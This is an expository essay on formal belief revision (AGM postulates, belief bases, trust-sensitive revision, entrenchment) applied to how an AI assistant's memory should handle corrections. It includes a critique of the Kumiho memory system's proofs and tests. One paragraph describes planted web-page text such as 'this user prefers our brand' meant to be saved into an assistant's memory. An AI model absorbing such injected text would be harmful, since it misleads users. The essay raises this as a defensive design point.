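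It begins by finding the largest subsets of $\{a,\ a \to c\}$ that do not imply $c$. The full set implies $c$, so it is out. The empty set doesn't imply $c$, but it is needlessly small. That leaves two candidates, which logicians call remainders:

$$\{a,\ a \to c\} \bot c = \{\{a\},\ \{a \to c\}\}$$

Next, a selection function $\gamma$ picks the best remainder, or several if they are equally good. The assistant then keeps only what the selected remainders have in common:

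$$A \div c = \bigcap \gamma(A \bot c)$$

If $\gamma$ picks $\{a\}$, the assistant keeps the belief about the allergy and gives up the rule linking it to amoxicillin. If $\gamma$ picks $\{a \to c\}$, the assistant keeps the rule and gives up the belief about the allergy. If $\gamma$ picks both sets, the assistant gives up both beliefs because the sets have no beliefs in common.

That third outcome avoids choosing between the allergy and the rule without a reason, though it looks wasteful. Olsson, in *Recovering From Tennant's Attack on Recovery*, calls it gratuitous to believe just one of several equally good candidates. Maxichoice contraction always chooses a single remainder, and full meet contraction always intersects all of them, which produces the forgetful assistant described above. Sensible behaviour lies between the two and requires some ranking of beliefs, which the logic doesn't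 supply.

The 1985 paper also proved a representation theorem, which states that an operation on a belief set is a partial meet contraction exactly when it satisfies six postulates. Five are unsurprising: the result contains all its logical consequences (Closure), no longer contains the unwanted claim unless that claim is a logical truth (Success), contains nothing new (Inclusion), is the same as the original set if the claim wasn't in it (Vacuity), and doesn't depend on how the claim is worded (Extensionality). The sixth, Recovery, has caused most of the arguments in the field.

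### Belief sets and belief bases

The pharmacist example used a list of two sentences, but the AGM model was designed for sets that contain all their consequences. Such sets are infinite, so a computer can't store every sentence in them. *From Doyle to AGM* also notes that exact AGM revision is intractable in the worst case. An assistant's memory is a finite list, which the theory calls a *belief base*. The agent holds the sentences in the base directly and believes other things only because they follow from those sentences.

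For an assistant, the important difference is what happens to conclusions. The table applies partial meet contraction to three bases when the assistant gives up the allergy belief, $a$. Each base has only one remainder, so there is no choice to make between remainders.

| Base before | Base after giving up $a$ | Does the assistant still believe Ana should avoid amoxicillin? |
|---|---|---|
| $\{a,\ a \to c\}$ | $\{a \to c\}$ | No |
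| $\{a,\ a \to c,\ c\}$ | $\{a \to c,\ c\}$ | Yes |
| $\{a,\ c\}$ | $\{c\}$ | Yes |

The bases $\{a,\ a \to c\}$ and $\{a,\ a \to c,\ c\}$ have the same consequences, so an assistant would give the same answers with either until Ana corrects it about the allergy. If it then removes $a$, it loses $c$ with the first base but keeps $c$ with the second, where $c$ was stored separately.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two people, Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob expects her to vote against it.

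Abe and Bob have the same belief set, so it can't represent the difference between them. In Ana's case, removing $a$ from the full belief set leaves two remainders. One contains $c$, and the other contains "Ana is allergic if and only if she should avoid amoxicillin". The selection function has to choose between them, but nothing in the set shows whether $c$ was only a conclusion from $a$.

Belief bases suit assistants better, but only if the base contains just what the assistant holds directly. If an assistant saves its inferences as separate entries, its memory has the form $\{a,\ a \to c,\ c\}$ or, more likely, $\{a,\ c\}$, since the language model can apply the rule connecting penicillin to amoxicillin without saving it. In both cases, when the letter arrives, the assistant removes "User is allergic to penicillin", adds "User is not allergic to penicillin", and keeps "User should avoid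 amoxicillin". The result is consistent, because a person can have other reasons to avoid a drug. The revision breaks no postulate, but Ana still receives a warning whose only basis is gone.

The assistant could avoid this by never saving inferences and deriving them again when needed, though this would be somewhat slower and less reliable. Alternatively, it could record that $c$ depends on $a$. Along these lines, the logician André Fuhrmann proposed that if someone retracts a sentence from the base, the result should contain nothing that was there "just because" of that sentence (quoted in Fermé 1998, a paper also called *On the Logic of Theory Change*). To apply this condition, a program needs information about which sentences those are, which a list of bare entries doesn't contain.

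A base also lets an agent add a new claim first and remove the conflicting one afterwards, which is called external revision. The Levi identity uses the opposite order. An assistant performs external revision if it saves the letter's result at once and looks for conflicts overnight. In the meantime its store contains a contradiction, but the entries are still distinct, so the assistant can sort them out later. This would not work with a belief set, because every sentence follows from a contradiction. All inconsistent belief sets are therefore the same set, the one containing every sentence, and the assistant could no longer tell Ana's history from anyone else's.

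### The argument over Recovery

The Recovery postulate is meant to prevent needless loss:

$$K \subseteq (K \div p) + p$$

If an agent stops believing $p$ and then comes to believe it again, it should regain all the beliefs it held before. This seems right for someone who believes there is a dollar in her pocket, briefly doubts it, and then finds the dollar.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sven Ove Hansson's counterexample to Recovery. Someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A knowledgeable friend then explains that the book is a historical novel, so the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had a child. Later, a reliable source reveals that she did have a child. The reader should now believe this, without a view on whether the child was a son or a daughter. But under Recovery, the beliefs in the son and the daughter both come back, although the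 novel was the only source for either.

This happens because a belief set contains so many consequences. Anyone who believes that Cleopatra had a son must also believe "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", because in classical logic a conditional is true whenever its second part is true. That conditional gives no support to the claim that she had a child, so partial meet contraction never removes it. When the reader learns that she had a child, the conditional restores the belief that she had a son. Fermé states the general result that for every belief $y$ lost in giving up $x$, the sentence $x \to y$ remains.

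The same kind of leftover belief could cause an error in a medical record. Suppose Ana's assistant believes that she is allergic to penicillin, and therefore that she has a drug allergy. After a vague message from her clinic, it gives up both beliefs but keeps the belief that if Ana has a drug allergy, she is allergic to penicillin. A year later she reacts badly to a sulfonamide, an unrelated kind of antibiotic, and the assistant records an allergy to it. This implies that Ana has a drug allergy, so the assistant concludes that she is allergic to penicillin.

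Recovery doesn't prevent needless loss. Olsson, who was defending the AGM model against a critic, accepts that full meet contraction satisfies Recovery and can still remove an unreasonable amount. Following the 1985 paper, he holds that Recovery may be necessary for minimal change but is not sufficient.

Hansson (1991), in *Belief contraction without recovery*, tried to replace Recovery with a more modest requirement, *Core-Retainment*. It allows an agent to give up $q$ when contracting by $p$ only if $q$ helps to imply $p$, meaning that some subset of the agent's beliefs doesn't imply $p$ on its own but does once $q$ is added. An assistant that forgets Ana's diet while giving up her allergy violates this, because "Ana is vegetarian" doesn't help any of its other beliefs imply the allergy.

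For belief sets, Core-Retainment is equivalent to Recovery given the other basic postulates, although it looks much weaker. The reason is again the leftover conditionals. A conditional $p \to q$, such as "If Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", can never help to imply $p$, because any beliefs that imply $p$ together with the conditional already imply $p$ without it. Core-Retainment therefore never permits an agent to drop the conditional when giving up $p$, and Recovery follows.

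Hansson concluded that reasonable contraction without Recovery seems impossible for belief sets but is possible for belief bases. A base contains "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son" only if someone wrote it down. If the base is {she had a son, she had a daughter}, giving up "she had a child" empties it, and then adding "she had a child" leaves the base with only that claim.

For bases, Hansson also formulated a stricter condition, *Relevance*. If $q$ is in the base $A$ but not in $A \div p$, then there must be a set $A'$ such that

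$$A \div p \subseteq A' \subseteq A, \qquad p \notin \mathrm{Cn}(A'), \qquad p \in \mathrm{Cn}(A' \cup \{q\})$$

Relevance lets the agent drop $q$ when giving up $p$ only if there is a set $A'$, containing everything the agent kept and perhaps some of what it dropped, that doesn't imply $p$ but would if $q$ were added. Core-Retainment is the same condition, except that $A'$ need not include everything the agent kept. Relevance does for bases what Recovery was supposed to do for belief sets, and it is one of four postulates that exactly characterise partial meet contraction on a base.

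Whether to require Recovery matters less for revision than for contraction alone. Fermé cites a theorem that the Levi identity turns any contraction satisfying the other five postulates, with or without Recovery, into a revision satisfying all six basic revision postulates. The leftover conditionals become harmless, because once the assistant believes that Ana is not allergic, every sentence beginning "if Ana is allergic" is trivially true. Recovery makes a difference when the assistant stops believing something without learning the opposite, as when Ana says she is no longer sure about her allergy.

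### Kumiho

In *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*, Park (2026) claims that Kumiho, a commercial memory system for AI agents, satisfies most of these postulates. This claim is precise enough to check, and developers seldom make such precise claims about memory products.

Kumiho stores memories in a graph. Each item, such as the user's favourite colour, has a series of versions that never change once written. Movable tags, such as "current", point to particular versions, and the agent's belief base is the content of all the versions that carry a tag. Three operations change it:

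- Revision writes a new version containing the new claim, links it to the old version as its successor, and moves the tag.
- Contraction removes the tag from every version whose content includes the unwanted claim, and marks the item as deprecated so that searches skip it.
- Expansion writes a version with the old content plus the new claim and tags it, without removing any tags.

Kumiho erases nothing, so an operator can look up what the agent believed earlier or restore it by moving a tag back. Park claims to have proved that Kumiho satisfies Success, Inclusion, Vacuity, Consistency and Extensionality, adapted to belief bases, as well as Relevance and Core-Retainment. Superexpansion and Subexpansion remain open, because proving them would require a ranking of beliefs that Kumiho doesn't yet have.

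Kumiho rejects Recovery. In Park's example, a version contains the beliefs $A$, $B$ and $C$. Contracting by $A$ removes the tag from the whole version, so $B$ and $C$ disappear as well. Adding $A$ again creates a new version that contains only $A$. Park defends this on the grounds that the old version is still in the archive, and that restoring $B$ and $C$ should be a deliberate, recorded step, not a silent effect of re-adding one belief. This is reasonable and gives the right answer about Cleopatra, but it doesn't explain why contracting by $A$ should also remove $B$ and $C$.

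#### Facts that cannot conflict

The proofs treat every stored fact as a separate symbol with no logical connection to any other. Park openly makes this choice to avoid a known result that some richer logics can't satisfy the AGM postulates. As a result, two different stored facts never formally contradict each other, even if one item contains "lives in Sydney" and another contains "lives in San Francisco". As with the marathon and the sprained ankle, the conflict depends on background knowledge, so a language model has to detect it and direct the new claim to the right item.

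Park acknowledges that for compound claims the agent must find the conflicting items itself, but treats simple claims as safe on the grounds that distinct facts are independent. The Sydney example involves only simple claims, and Kumiho satisfies Consistency there because the proof's definitions don't count them as conflicting.

In such a logic, the five basic postulates require very little. Even a list that adds facts and never removes any satisfies all five. It contains each new fact (Success), adds nothing else (Inclusion) and keeps everything old (Vacuity). It can't become inconsistent, because stored facts never conflict, and it satisfies Extensionality because two simple facts are equivalent only if they are identical. Yet the list would still hold both of Ana's claims about her allergy, if the denial was stored as a separate fact, "Ana has no penicillin allergy".

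Kumiho does worse than the list on Vacuity. In Park's worked example, a user who preferred warm tones now prefers cool ones, and Kumiho replaces the old preference with the new one, which is obviously what the user wants. But under the paper's logic the two preferences are independent facts, so the new one contradicts nothing, and Vacuity requires the agent to keep both. The proof assumes that no tag moves when there is no contradiction, but the definition of revision always moves the tag. A rule that a user has at most one current preference per topic could repair this, but Park lists that kind of rule among the things the logic cannot express.

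Extensionality is similarly limited. It guarantees equal treatment only for identical symbols, and the agent chooses the symbols when it turns a conversation into entries. "Antibiotics cure colds" and "a cold will clear up with antibiotics" could be stored as unrelated facts under different items, so correcting one would leave the other in place. Park accepts that the guarantees apply only after this conversion, and describes keeping it consistent as a matter of prompt engineering.

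#### The proof of Relevance

The most serious problem is with Relevance. Suppose Kumiho has stored a session with Ana as one version containing "Ana is vegetarian" and "Ana is allergic to penicillin". Ana says she is no longer sure about the allergy, and the agent contracts by that belief. This removes the tag from the version, so "Ana is vegetarian" also drops out of Kumiho's belief set.

Relevance permits this only if restoring "Ana is vegetarian" to some suitable set of beliefs would bring the allergy back, and it never would, since the two are independent. Park concedes in the proof that "Adding B back does not by itself restore A", but argues that the requirement is still met because $B$ disappeared only because it shared a version with $A$. This explains the loss, but Relevance requires a logical connection, and being stored together isn't one. Park makes the same concession in the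 proof of Core-Retainment, which fails for the same reason. The paper states the two postulates as the same condition, because its version of Relevance omits the requirement that $A'$ include everything the agent kept.

Kumiho can avoid the loss by storing one belief per item, which Park supports as an option. Giving up the allergy belief then removes only that belief, as Relevance requires. But adding it back restores the base exactly, so Recovery holds too. The same is true of any base of independent facts, because Relevance allows the agent to drop only the fact it is giving up, and re-adding that fact undoes the change. A system with this logic therefore can't satisfy Relevance and violate Recovery when it gives up a stored fact, which is the combination Park claims. The apparently principled rejection of Recovery is a side effect of storing several beliefs together.

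Independence also has a drawback in the pharmacist example. Kumiho's contraction looks for entries that contain the unwanted claim. If the allergy and the rule about amoxicillin were in separate entries and together implied that Ana should avoid amoxicillin, contraction by that conclusion would find nothing to remove. Partial meet contraction was designed for this case, but Park presents Kumiho's approach as a deliberate choice to avoid computing consequences.

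#### What the tests show

Park also ran 49 automated test scenarios, and Kumiho passed them all. Each scenario creates beliefs in a fresh graph, revises or contracts them, and checks the result against one of the seven postulates. Some are meant to be difficult, with ten rapid revisions of the same item, items named "color" and "colour", or long chains of dependent beliefs.

These tests are useful evidence that the software works as intended in the situations tested. They cannot prove the postulates, because each postulate is a claim about every possible base and input, and a single counterexample refutes it. The tests for Vacuity, Relevance and Core-Retainment all passed, although counterexamples to each postulate follow from the paper's own definitions. Either no scenario covered those cases or the checks were looser than the postulates.

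The tests also examine the graph rather than the agent's answers. Park describes one real case in which a user's favourite colour changed from blue to black. Kumiho created the new version and moved the tag correctly, but a later search for "favorite color" returned both versions and ranked blue first (4.70 against 3.27). Under the formal model, the agent should not have been able to see blue at all. The old version probably got through because the paper's filter skips deprecated items, and a revision doesn't deprecate the item. In practice, the agent relies on a prompt instruction to prefer the most recent memory when two conflict.

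Kumiho's benchmark results don't fill this gap. Kumiho scores well on LoCoMo, a test of recall over long conversations, but Park notes that LoCoMo's questions never require a system to detect a contradiction or replace a belief. He says the critical missing evaluation is a test in which the right answer depends on a correct revision.

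## When a user's word should be accepted

One of the AGM postulates, Success, requires the agent to believe every new claim. This works better for the clinic's letter than for Ana's remark that antibiotics cure colds. The assistant believes that viruses cause colds and that antibiotics don't affect viruses. To believe Ana, it must give up at least one of these beliefs, which could make its answers to other questions worse, such as what to do about flu. If it then reads a medical reference that contradicts Ana, Success requires it to change its belief back, and to change it again if Ana repeats her claim.

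Researchers call rules that drop Success *non-prioritised revision*, because a new claim no longer takes priority over old ones. Fermé (1999) joked in *Revising the AGM Postulates* that anyone who rejected the case for such rules would illustrate it by preferring old information to new.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole claim

The simplest of these rules either accept a claim in full or ignore it. In *screened revision*, which David Makinson proposed, there is a set $A$ of sentences that no revision may remove. Fermé gives the definition as

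$$K \,\#_A\, p = \begin{cases} K \ast p & \text{if } p \text{ is consistent with } K \cap A \\ K & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $K \cap A$ contains the protected sentences that the agent believes, and the revision $\ast$ must keep them. If the two facts about viruses and antibiotics are in $A$, the assistant ignores Ana's claim about colds because it contradicts them. Her claims about her diet and her allergy contradict nothing protected, so it accepts both. But it would also accept "honey cures colds", unless someone had thought to protect a sentence about honey.

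Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001), in *Credibility Limited Revision*, start from a set $C$ of credible sentences instead:

$$K \circ p = \begin{cases} K \ast p & \text{if } p \in C \\ K & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Fermé illustrates the idea with two friends. Marco says he is having lunch with his father, and Elías says he is having lunch with King Gustav. The listener believes Marco but not Elías.

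Much of the theory concerns what properties $C$, the set of credible sentences, should have. Plausibly, if a sentence is credible, so is everything that follows from it. But two sentences can each be credible without being credible together, as with "Ana is allergic" and "Ana isn't allergic". One version of screened revision is a special case in which $C$ contains every sentence consistent with the protected set.

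Hansson and colleagues also showed that keeping Vacuity, the AGM rule that an agent simply adds any claim compatible with its beliefs, requires $C$ to include every such claim. An assistant that kept Vacuity would therefore believe anything it heard about subjects on which it had no view, and these are the subjects on which it is easiest to mislead.

All-or-nothing rules also handle mixed messages badly. Suppose Ana writes, "I'm allergic to penicillin and antibiotics cure colds, so which one should I take?" If the assistant treats her two statements as a single claim and rejects it because antibiotics don't cure colds, it also ignores her allergy.

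Hansson and colleagues discuss a similar pair of claims: that Australia has a living dinosaur, and that it has a living tree of a species from the dinosaurs' time. An agent that rejects the dinosaur claim may also reject the two claims together. Subexpansion, one of the supplementary AGM postulates, would require the agent to accept the tree claim on hearing both, but under an all-or-nothing rule it can't accept one without the other. Hansson and colleagues therefore weaken Subexpansion so that it applies only when the agent accepts the dinosaur claim. This makes the logic consistent, but the agent still learns nothing about the tree.

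### Accepting part of a claim

Fermé and Hansson (1999), in *Selective revision*, let the agent revise by part of a claim:

$$K \circ p = K \ast f(p)$$

The function $f$ turns each claim $p$ into the part worth accepting. Normally $f(p)$ follows logically from $p$, so $f$ can weaken a claim but can't add to it. In Fermé's example, a child says that a dinosaur has broken grandma's vase, and the parent believes only that the vase is broken.

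Let $v$ stand for "Ana is vegetarian", $a$ for "Ana is allergic to penicillin" and $c$ for "antibiotics cure colds". If Ana asserts $v \wedge a \wedge c$, a sensible $f$ returns $v \wedge a$. If she asserts only $c$, it returns something trivially true, such as "antibiotics cure colds or they don't", so the assistant's beliefs don't change. The function $f$ filters only what users say, so it does not check the warning about amoxicillin, which the assistant inferred.

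The theory leaves the choice of $f$ open, but Fermé's three characterisation theorems assume that $f$ returns a claim unchanged whenever it is compatible with $K$. This matters for an assistant because its beliefs are split between the memory store and the model's general knowledge. The store holds a few notes about Ana, and none mentions colds before she does. A filter that compares new claims only with the store will find $c$ compatible and accept it. To detect a conflict, the filter would also have to compare $c$ with the model's general knowledge.

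In *Trust as a Precursor to Belief Revision*, Booth and Hunter (2018) see no reason to believe an untrusted source merely because its report is consistent with one's beliefs. They derive $f$ from a description of what each source can tell apart. In their example, a doctor tells a patient that she has a throat infection and that the jewel in her necklace is not a diamond. The patient should believe the diagnosis and ignore the remark about the jewel.

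The method works with *states*, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. Two questions, whether Ana is vegetarian and whether antibiotics cure colds, give four states. For each source $B$, the agent sorts the states into groups called cells, and trusts $B$ to distinguish two states only if they are in different cells. Ana knows whether she is vegetarian but has no special knowledge of colds, so she gets two cells: the two states in which she is vegetarian and the two in which she isn't. When $B$ reports $p$, the agent takes every cell that contains at least one state where $p$ is true:

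$$\Pi_B[p] = \bigcup \{\Pi_B(s) \mid s \models p\}$$

Here $\Pi_B(s)$ is the cell that contains state $s$. From these states the agent selects the ones it finds most plausible given its earlier beliefs, then believes whatever is true in all of them. In the table, the assistant initially has no view about Ana's diet and believes that antibiotics don't cure colds.

| Ana's report | States in $\Pi_B[p]$ | What the assistant then believes |
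|---|---|---|
| "I'm vegetarian" | The two in which she is vegetarian | She is vegetarian; antibiotics don't cure colds |
| "Antibiotics cure colds" | All four | The same as before |
| Both together | The two in which she is vegetarian | She is vegetarian; antibiotics don't cure colds |

If every state had its own cell, the assistant would trust Ana on everything, and the rule would reduce to ordinary AGM revision. If all states shared one cell, nothing she said could change its beliefs.

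The allergy is a harder case. Suppose Ana got a rash as a child while taking penicillin for an infection. She knows about the rash but can't tell whether the drug or the infection caused it, so the states "rash and allergy" and "rash but no allergy" belong in the same cell. If she reports that she had a rash and is allergic, the assistant believes that she had the rash, but believes that she is allergic only if it would have concluded that from the rash alone.

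Booth and Hunter also let the cells depend on what the agent currently believes. An assistant could take Ana's word on her allergy until the letter arrives, then stop trusting her on that one question. If she later mentioned the allergy out of habit, her remark would not override the test.

The binary version of the method fails when two trusted sources contradict each other at the same time, because no state fits both reports. The earlier *Belief Revision and Trust* (Hunter, 2014) deals with this by replacing the cells with distances. The greater the distance between two states for a given source, the more the agent trusts that source to tell them apart. If the clinic's distance between "allergic" and "not allergic" is greater than Ana's, the assistant believes the clinic.

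### What Ana said and whether it is true

Garapa (2022), who extended selective revision to belief bases, points out in a footnote that the dinosaur example depends on what counts as the new information. The parent should accept only part of "a dinosaur broke the vase", but all of "my daughter told me that a dinosaur broke the vase".

An assistant can use both readings. It always accepts "Ana said $p$", which keeps Success for reports, and uses a separate rule to decide whether to accept $p$. Attributed storage handles the first step, and trust-sensitive revision is a reasonable candidate for the second.

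Keeping a record of what a user said is useful even when the assistant doesn't believe it. Under credibility-limited revision alone, a rejected claim leaves the assistant's beliefs unchanged. Suppose Ana mentions that a common painkiller has been in short supply, and the assistant doubts it. A week later, it finds a notice from the manufacturer confirming the shortage. It can recognize that she was right and correct its earlier answer to her only if it kept a record of what she said.

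"Always" applies only when Ana has actually asserted $p$. People joke, write fiction, quote others and try out ideas. If Ana asks, "Say I'm allergic to penicillin, what would I take?", she hasn't asserted that she is allergic. Someone else may also be typing on her account. The rule for accepting reports is safe only if the extraction step can recognise an assertion and identify who made it.

### What the user is an authority on

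None of these papers sets trust levels for the users of an AI assistant, but limiting trust by subject suggests some defaults.

Ana's word about her own preferences should be nearly final. If she says she is vegetarian and then asks for a chicken recipe, she may be cooking for a friend, and the assistant should not conclude that she isn't really vegetarian. The main exception is vocabulary, since some people who call themselves vegetarian eat fish. Ana is the authority on what she eats but not on how other people use the word, and recipes for her should be based on what she eats.

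A user's word on her own history and health deserves strong but defeasible trust. She knows where she has lived, what hurts and what a doctor told her. She is less reliable on what caused a symptom, and a test result or a medical record can outweigh her memory.

On general questions about the world, a user's word should count for about as much as that of any member of the public. On a question about antibiotics, that is very little. But if she says that the pharmacy on her street closes at six, she is probably better informed than the model, so it shouldn't give all her claims about the world the same weight.

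Topics are therefore only a rough guide to expertise. Hunter makes the same point with the example of a doctor who might be an expert on lung infections in factory workers but not in the crew of a space shuttle. Cells can represent such distinctions, which a list of trusted topics would leave out.

### Harder cases

Suppose Ana is a pharmacist and says that the advice on a certain drug changed last month. The assistant's training may predate the change, so it should probably trust her over its own knowledge, or at least look the matter up. *A System for Updating Trust and Performing Belief Revision* (Hunter and Tadey, 2023) presents a tool that raises or lowers trust in a source according to the accuracy of its past reports. This would suit an expert user if the assistant could find out who was right. In conversation it often can't, and if it judged Ana's accuracy by its own beliefs, it would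 trust her less each time she correctly contradicted it. It should therefore adjust its trust in her only when independent evidence has shown whether she was right.

Claims of expertise are harder to handle. When Ana says "I'm a pharmacist", she is talking about her own life, and she is normally a good source on that. But if the assistant accepts the claim and therefore trusts everything she says about drugs, it gives up the care it would otherwise have taken with that subject because of one unverified sentence.

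Booth and Hunter prove that their rule is open to something similar, which they call manipulation. Their example is a lamp that takes two batteries, one supplied by you and the other by an adversary. The lamp is dim with one good battery and bright with two. You believe that your battery works, and the adversary tests the lamp in private. If they report that their own battery works, you shouldn't believe it, because they may have seen a dim light that came from yours. But you trust them to tell bright from dim, so if they report that both batteries work, under the rule you believe them. The adversary can therefore convince you that their battery works by making the stronger claim that both do.

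Booth and Hunter regard this as a natural consequence of trusting someone. It is harder to justify for an assistant that can't see who is typing. The assistant could reasonably rely on the claimed profession where a mistake would do little harm, such as when choosing technical vocabulary, and still check specific claims about doses.

Claims about other people need more care than claims about the user. "My brother Leo is allergic to nuts" is useful if Ana is planning dinner, and she is likely to know. But she is a witness to Leo's life, and her near-final authority over her own preferences doesn't extend to his. If she says after an argument that Leo is a liar, the assistant should store at most that she said so, because Leo isn't there to correct the entry.

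Text from a file or web page isn't the user's word, even if it arrives through her account. By uploading the letter, Ana implies only that it came from her clinic. The clinic is an authority on her allergy test result, but not on her diet. If the letter mentions in passing that she eats meat, her own statement about her diet should prevail.

A web page has no authority over Ana's preferences, so "this user prefers our brand" on a page she asked the assistant to summarise should not become a belief about her. This is a security risk because people can write such text in the hope that an assistant will save it. The software that received the text must label its source, because the text could be written to look as if it came from the user.

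### Deferring, doubting and asking

The case for accepting a user's word is strongest where the assistant knows least. Most of what Ana says about herself is true, and the assistant usually has no better source. Asking her to prove her diet would be insulting, and asking for medical records before noting an allergy would be intrusive. The assistant could also be wrong to doubt her, since its knowledge may be out of date and unusual things do happen to people. If it is wrong, she has to argue with it or do without its help.

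However, MIST showed that stored misconceptions can pull a model toward wrong answers, and Ana may have forgotten mentioning hers by the time it affects an answer. She presumably asks about colds because she wants to get better, so repeating her mistake back to her doesn't help her, even if it is polite.

The second argument seems decisive for claims about the world, and the first for preferences. They conflict over history and health, where the user usually knows best but a mistake can be serious. An assistant can leave room for doubt there without being rude. It can record "Ana says she is allergic to penicillin" without comment, and the entry wouldn't offend her if she opened her memory settings. "Ana wrongly thinks she is allergic" would offend her, and nobody has grounds for it before the test.

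The assistant can also ask the user a question, which is worth the interruption if the answer would change what the assistant does and the user is likely to know it. There is no reason to question Ana about being vegetarian. Nor should the assistant ask whether she is sure about antibiotics, because her confidence isn't evidence about colds. It should tell her what antibiotics do. Her allergy does justify a question, ideally when she needs an antibiotic rather than when she first mentions the allergy in passing.

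Trust-sensitive revision also helps an assistant choose what to ask. "What happened when you took it, and did anyone test you?" is a better question for Ana than "Are you really allergic?", which invites her to repeat a conclusion she may be unable to check. She can tell what happened and whether she was tested, and answering might also lead her to get the test.

### Acting on a claim without believing it

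The assistant has to respond to Ana before anyone answers the question. It can do so without deciding whether she is allergic, because avoiding amoxicillin can be sensible even if she probably isn't.

Let $P$ be the probability that she is allergic, $h$ the harm of taking amoxicillin if she is, and $d$ the cost of avoiding it if she isn't, perhaps because the alternative works less well. Caution is the better choice when its expected cost is lower:

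$$(1 - P)\,d < P\,h, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad P > \frac{d}{d + h}$$

If the harm were 99 times as bad as needless avoidance, caution would be right at any probability above 1%. The numbers are illustrative, but the probability that justifies caution is clearly far below any that would reasonably justify belief.

In Booth and Hunter's model, an agent that fully trusts a source when it reports $p$ must also trust it when it reports the opposite. This is plausible as a principle for belief, since if Ana can tell when she is allergic to a drug, she can also tell when she isn't. But it would be reckless as a principle for action, because she only misses out on a useful drug if she wrongly says she is allergic, whereas she could have a severe reaction if she wrongly says she isn't. An assistant can give both statements the same credence and still demand more evidence before it acts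 on her statement that she isn't allergic.

Caution sometimes means leaving a user's unverified claim out of the advice. If Ana says that antibiotics cure colds, acting on her claim would mean encouraging her to take a drug that has side effects and won't help.

Philosophers disagree about whether decisions should follow probabilities in this way or follow what the agent knows. The dispute involves the dogmatism puzzle, in which an assistant that knew Ana was allergic could conclude that any contrary evidence must be misleading, and decide to ignore the clinic's letter before reading it. Salow (2024) writes in *Fallibility and Dogmatism* that the best existing replies hold that underlying probabilities should govern decisions. Salow considers this an overreaction and argues that closer attention to belief revision, and to the different ways knowledge can guide decisions, dissolves the puzzle.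 An assistant can avoid the problem more simply by not treating an untested allergy as known.

The assistant should also keep the precaution separate from the belief when it writes to memory. "User should avoid amoxicillin" reads like an established medical fact. "Avoid amoxicillin until a test settles whether Ana is allergic to penicillin" protects her just as well and includes the condition for lifting the precaution. When the letter arrives, the assistant can accept the negative result and still suggest that Ana show the letter to whoever prescribes her next antibiotic and tell them about the childhood rash.

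## Ranking beliefs to decide which one gives way

Once the assistant accepts that Ana is not allergic to penicillin, it still has to decide which other beliefs to give up. Partial meet contraction leaves that choice to a selection function but doesn't specify how the function should choose. *Revisions of Knowledge Systems Using Epistemic Entrenchment* (Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1988) bases the choice on *epistemic entrenchment*, an ordering of beliefs by how reluctant the agent is to give them up.

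### Conditions on the ordering

Here $p \le q$ means that $p$ is at most as entrenched as $q$, and $p < q$ means that $p$ is less entrenched than $q$. The ordering must meet five conditions.

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If $p \le q$ and $q \le r$, then $p \le r$ | The ordering has no cycles of strict preference |
| Dominance | If $p$ implies $q$, then $p \le q$ | A claim is never harder to give up than its own consequences, because giving up a consequence means giving up the claim too |
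| Conjunctiveness | $p \le p \wedge q$ or $q \le p \wedge q$ | "Both $p$ and $q$" is at least as entrenched as one of its parts |
| Minimality | If $K$ is consistent, $p \notin K$ exactly when $p \le q$ for all $q$ | Claims that the agent doesn't believe are at the bottom |
| Maximality | If $q \le p$ for all $q$, then $p$ is a logical truth | Only logical truths are at the top, so every other belief can be given up |

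Transitivity, Dominance and Conjunctiveness together imply that any two sentences are comparable. The assistant must therefore rank its belief about Ana's diet against its belief about what causes colds, even if the two never conflict.

Dominance and Conjunctiveness also restrict how low an inference can rank. The amoxicillin warning follows from the allergy and the rule linking the two, so it must be at least as entrenched as the weaker of those premises. Ranking everything the assistant inferred below everything Ana said breaks the conditions whenever the inference is logically valid, because the assistant can't give up the warning while keeping both premises. If the inference seems doubtful, the rule behind it should rank low.

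The ordering determines what survives when the agent gives up $p$. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the contraction rule is

$$q \in K \div p \iff q \in K \text{ and } \big(p < p \vee q \ \text{ or } \ p \in \mathrm{Cn}(\varnothing)\big)$$

The last part covers logical truths, which no agent can give up. Otherwise, the agent keeps $q$ if $p$ is less entrenched than "$p$ or $q$". Since "$p$ or $q$" is false only when both beliefs are false, this means the agent finds it less plausible that both are wrong than that $p$ is wrong.

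### The same beliefs with different rankings

An agent can represent this ordering by giving each possible world a rank, with 0 for the most plausible worlds. It believes whatever is true in all the rank-0 worlds. A belief's entrenchment is the rank of the lowest-ranked world in which it is false. Let $a$ stand for "Ana is allergic to penicillin" and $c$ for "Ana should avoid amoxicillin". The table gives two possible rankings.

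| World | Rank if there may be another reason for the warning | Rank if the warning depends on the allergy |
|---|---|---|
| Allergic, should avoid amoxicillin | 0 | 0 |
| Allergic, need not avoid it | 3 | 3 |
| Not allergic, should avoid it | 1 | 2 |
| Not allergic, need not avoid it | 2 | 1 |

With either ranking, the assistant believes $a$ and $c$, and the entrenchment of $a$ is 1. With the ranks in the middle column, the entrenchment of $a \vee c$ is 2, because that is the rank of the only world where both claims are false. This is higher than the entrenchment of $a$, so the assistant keeps its belief in the warning ($c$) when it gives up its belief in the allergy ($a$). With the ranks in the right-hand column, the entrenchment of $a \vee c$ is 1, the same as that of $a$, so the assistant gives up both beliefs.

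Comparing the possible worlds directly gives the same result. To stop believing $a$, the assistant adds the most plausible world without the allergy to those it already considers possible. It keeps $c$ if $c$ is also true in that added world.

The middle column would suit Ana if she took another medicine that interacts with amoxicillin. The right-hand column suits her actual case, where the allergy is the only basis for the warning. Both outcomes are logically permissible, and the assistant starts with the same beliefs in each, so only the ranking determines whether it keeps the warning.

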